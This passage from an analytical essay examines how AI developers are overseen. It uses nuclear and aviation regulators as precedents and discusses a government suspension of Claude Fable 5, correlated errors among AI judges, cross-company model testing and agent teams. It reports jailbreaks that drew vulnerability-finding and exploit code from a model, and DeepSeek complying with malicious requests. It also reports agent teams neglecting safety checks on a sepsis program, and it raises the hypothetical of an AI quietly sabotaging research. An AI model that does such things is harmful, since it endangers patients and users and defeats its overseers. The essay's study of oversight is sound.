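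The centre was already weak. In April its new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Its annual budget is $10 million, less than a twelfth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Its defenders think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The defenders have a point, since a test result has little effect if nobody with power reads it. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, and without published reports outsiders can't tell whether the White House acted on a finding or suppressed it. If the centre resumed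 publishing, it would matter much less whom it reports to.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is puzzling under a crude version of capture theory, in which an industry should prefer a weak tester. OpenAI may want better tests. It may also prefer one friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators, and either motive would lead to the same request.

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and still publishes test results on named models. It helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before that model's release in June 2026. Britain also has fewer large AI developers to protect, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

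But the institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. On the same day in February 2025, the department announced the institute's current name and an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Like its American counterpart, the institute has no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop one. It seems freer than CAISI to publish a warning, but it is further from the officials who could act against an American developer.

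### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

Governments have depended on a dangerous technology before and still regulated it. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The AEC also made the country's nuclear weapons.

The conflict became public in the early 1970s, at long hearings on the systems that cool a reactor in an emergency. Experts at the AEC's own laboratories seriously doubted that the systems would work, and some said the agency had discouraged them from speaking up. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

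The split did not change attitudes immediately, partly because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The NRC then tightened its rules considerably. Within a few decades, the industry's usual complaint was that the NRC was too strict and slow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators always end up serving the companies they regulate.

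But Congress did not give the NRC authority over most of the weapons plants. The Department of Energy and its predecessor kept supervising their own contractors in secret. In 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that had made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. So the reform worked fairly well for regulating companies and much less well for regulating the state's own use of the technology.

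An AI regulator modelled on the NRC might similarly regulate commercial products well but have no authority over military ones. Its independence would also depend on who could dismiss its leaders. In June 2025, Trump removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how a regulator with strong legal powers can still depend on the company it regulates. In 1996, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. But the FAA never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorised people on Boeing's payroll to do much of the work on its behalf.

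Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

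A US House committee investigation published in 2020 uncovered a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who did checks for the FAA reported potential "undue pressure". After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash, after most other major regulators had.

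Delegation has a better record than this case alone suggests. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. But airliner crashes are public and investigators can usually establish their causes, so a regulator that misses a fault will eventually learn of it. An AI model that quietly sabotaged research or taught its successors bad habits might cause no obvious failure for anyone to investigate.

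Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the plane. The government took these steps even though it depends on Boeing as a major exporter and military supplier. Dependence on a company therefore does not rule out firm action against it, but it seems to delay that action until people have been hurt or nearly hurt.

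### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against an AI model before any public disaster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was meant for selected security organisations. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

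The reason was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

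This strongly suggests that the jailbreak did not justify the order, although Anthropic was testing a claim that had caused it to lose its best product. Its account of the government's evidence is also one-sided, because the government never published its own account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

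The legal basis was shaky too. The Commerce Department had treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had for years published advice that remote use of cloud software was not one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order's worldwide scope "without precedent" and reports that a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

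The order is clear evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a government which needs AI will never stop a leading model, because the Commerce Department cut off users' access to one in an afternoon. But the order is poor evidence that the government can regulate AI well. Officials had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action, and they seem to have acted on information from a single company, Amazon. Amazon had conflicting interests, since it is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and also sells its own AI models.

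Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. The timing fits, and the order covered only Anthropic's models when others could do the same things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining itself. But two weeks later, according to Mayer Brown, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests a wider worry about cyberattacks. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell which motive was behind the order.

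The government eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a letter that day, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The rest of the order ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic says researchers at the federal testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

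Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, thinks Anthropic had good reasons to appease the administration, including its federal contracts and its planned IPO. In capture theory the company influences the regulator, but here the regulator had at least as much power to influence the company. A government that can switch off a product without publishing its reasons can use that power to make the product safer or to win concessions unrelated to safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing.

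Anthropic objected to the order but wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. Such a process would also make it harder to block releases as punishment, because officials would have to show a court that they had applied the same standard to everyone.

In the meantime, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, a large allocation of computing power and help from its technical staff. That is a lot of help for a centre with $10 million a year, and it should let the testers find more. But they will be using Anthropic's computers and working beside its engineers, in a position similar to the FAA's at Boeing.

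## Can several overseers with different ties make up for one another?

If every overseer has ties, it may help to choose several whose ties differ, so that no single pressure or blind spot affects them all. Historians similarly give more weight to an account of a battle when two enemies agree on it. Government testers who work on Anthropic's computers, for example, may come to trust Claude too much. OpenAI's engineers probably won't, because OpenAI sells a competing model, but they have other reasons to misjudge Claude.

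These overseers all watch the same company, unlike the guards in Hurwicz's circle, who watch one another. How much another overseer helps depends on how often it is wrong in the same cases as the others.

### What ten judges are worth

Suppose n judges score the same model and someone averages their scores. Each score is the true value plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged score is then

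σ²·(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation ρ of 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. As the number of judges n grows, the equivalent number m approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. Ten judges with ρ at 0.15 are equivalent to about 4.3, so halving the correlation among the original ten helps more than adding any number of judges with ρ at 0.3.

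The formula holds for a plain average of equally noisy judges. The ceiling also assumes that every pair of judges has equally correlated errors, so adding a very different kind of judge could take the panel past it. Averaging removes only errors that vary from judge to judge. If all ten judges rate Claude one point too high, their average will be one point too high as well. You can't detect this error from ρ, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation.

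Even when ρ is low, overseers can all miss the same serious problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), an analysis of panels of AI judges, distinguishes judges that fail together in general from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. Suppose ten judges make independent errors on 10% of ordinary cases, but all of them miss one kind of deception, which makes up 1% of cases. ρ is only about 0.08, and the panel is equivalent to 5.7 independent judges, but adding a hundred more judges like these would not catch that deception.

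### Do models from different companies err together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the wrong answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

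Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in the smaller dataset and 7 in the larger one, other things being equal. Accuracy had a larger effect in the smaller dataset, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models. This fits what Goel and colleagues found with CAPA. It also means that a developer who looks for an independent judge among its strongest rivals is choosing from the models whose errors overlap most.

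These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly for nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

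The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave almost the same result. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

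Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025. But Kohli got a figure of 2.0 when the judges chose the better of two answers, which is closer to what AI judges do in practice. The figure for human annotators on the sentence pairs was 5.8, so their errors overlapped much less than the models' did.

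*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for product descriptions in online shops. Its 21 judges, some of them the same model with different prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Here, though, the panel beat every individual judge, so panels can be worth having.

A developer that has nine judges like Kohli's would gain the equivalent of 0.03 of an independent judge by adding a tenth. An equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the models' would add one whole independent judge, provided the average gave that person's score enough weight. Money for a larger panel would probably be better spent on such a person or on a test that runs the code.

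### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. API access let the testers see how a model answered, but not how the other company had trained it.

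OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at protecting secret instructions but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

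Each company published some results that favoured its competitor. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its own research priorities, which suggests that Anthropic revealed few complete surprises. But Anthropic did test topics that OpenAI had not emphasised, such as how models behave as whistleblowers.

The companies' tests also had blind spots. In one test, OpenAI replayed prompts that people had discovered while attacking particular models. Claude did well, but OpenAI acknowledged that a prompt that exploits one model's weakness may miss the weaknesses of another. OpenAI's automated grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak scenario these made Claude look worse than it was.

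Rivalry removes the usual financial reason for leniency, because OpenAI gains nothing by praising Claude and might win customers by criticising it. But OpenAI and Anthropic each know that the other can retaliate with a harsh report. Both also need investors, so they share an interest in public confidence in AI. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rival is therefore more likely to publicise a fault that only Claude has than one that its own models share.

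The shared interest doesn't always lead companies to act together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause, in August 2026, came days after Anthropic had insisted its own measures were strong enough for it to continue.

The exercise has not led to a regular arrangement. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked API access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

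In 2026 the two companies discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other again, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the terms covered API access to commercial models but not unreleased ones, and neither company would keep the other's data. These tests could not have stopped a release either.

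Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies drafted contracts but then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that lawyers may have worried about liability, since a company that released a model after a rival's written warning would have created evidence against itself. If this guess is right, the prospect of a lawsuit makes a warning more powerful but also makes companies less willing to let anyone write one.

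*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. The idea comes from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. A joint body could test more often than two rivals who have to negotiate each time. But it would answer to the companies together, so it would lack a rival's main advantage, the wish to find something wrong. The SEC oversees the stockbrokers' body, and an AI version would need a similar overseer.

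### Opponents as overseers

Employees who go public with a danger have often seen the evidence themselves, and the company did not appoint them as overseers and cannot edit what they say. But most employees see only a small part of the company. Those who leave lose their access and may still own shares in the company.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development soon after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused the calls, and a general warning gives a regulator little to act on. California's frontier AI law gives special protection to whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem by accident may not qualify.

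Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and make its managers testify under oath, and the company can't choose the judge or cut the judge's salary. But judges often depend on technical experts hired by the two sides. A court also gets no evidence until someone sues, usually after the harm, when it can compensate victims but can't prevent a catastrophe. Lawsuits against American cigarette companies in the 1990s brought out millions of pages of internal documents, which showed that the companies had known for decades how dangerous smoking was.

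Journalists don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they have no right to see its models or records, so they rely on leaks and interviews. That can be enough to change a company's behaviour, as it was when Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. But journalists' employers can have ties to developers. Later that month, Vox's parent company announced a deal to license its content to OpenAI.

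A foreign government may have no AI company of its own to protect and no military contract with the developer. Its main problem is getting access to the developer's models. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, for Anthropic the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute published tests of two new OpenAI models in December, so OpenAI at least seems to have cooperated again, but Britain could not have forced it to. The EU has more leverage, because a developer that defies it could lose a market of about 450 million people.

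Governments don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025, the American testing centre reported that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to sell well abroad. That gave it a reason to make DeepSeek look bad, but anyone, including DeepSeek, could repeat the tests.

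Opponents can thus be biased towards alarm, just as a company's friends can be biased towards reassurance. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so averaging the verdicts can't be relied on to cancel them. It makes more sense to give extra weight to an opponent's verdict that a model is safe, and to ask for repeatable evidence when an opponent says it is dangerous.

### Leaving it to the others

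More overseers may mean less checking by each. In an experiment the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others could hear, 31% did. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 84%, about the same as for one person who thinks nobody else can hear.

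Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*, which follows up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* by Shen, Zhu and colleagues. In one task, agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

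Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for two other models. On a task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a single agent's behavior, or even from the team's results on another task.

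Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

This explanation is less certain than the gap itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour knowing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

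Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. With both in place, the sepsis teams did about as well as a single agent. In another task, writing consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's.

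All the agents were Claude models, and they were building things rather than auditing a company, so the results may not carry over to institutions. But the results are a reason to be wary of simply adding reviewers. If METR, a government institute and a paid auditor all examine a model, each may assume that another has tested it for sabotage. They could agree in writing who is responsible for testing for each danger. The public would then depend more on whichever overseer takes the lead, whatever its ties, so the others should stay free to publish their own findings.

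### One approval or all of them

Letting a company pick a lenient overseer does more harm when there are more overseers to choose from. Suppose five overseers would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of one another. If the company needs only one approval and can keep asking, it will get one 41% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one overseer. If it needs all five approvals, the chance that it gets them falls to 1 in 100,000.

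The real figure would be much higher because the overseers' errors would be correlated. Requiring every overseer's approval also blocks more safe models. If five independent overseers each wrongly reject 5% of safe models, together they will block 23% of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Their concern about trade secrets is reasonable, and seeking this control doesn't show that they chose evaluators for leniency. But companies can more easily turn down an evaluator who insists on publishing freely if others will accept their terms. A common minimum standard, such as AEF-1, counters this only if evaluators refuse to go below it.

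### The same tools

Overseers with very different ties may still use the same AI models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that one researcher who analysed how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face concluded that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI. If an auditor, a court's expert and a journalist all ask Claude to summarise the same logs, they may all miss what Claude leaves out. If shared tools raised the correlation between five overseers' errors from 0.1 to 0.4, the group would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent overseers instead of 3.6.

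Using different models helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some firms had picked the same model, but different models also tended to reject the same people.

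Shared information can do the same damage without any AI. The credit rating agencies had no part in Andersen's audits of Enron, but they relied on the accounts Andersen had approved, and they rated Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt.

Overseers could reduce the overlap by publishing which models they used and which documents they took from the company. If METR disclosed that it had used Claude to read the logs, for example, a government institute could use another developer's model and also have people read a random sample of the raw logs.
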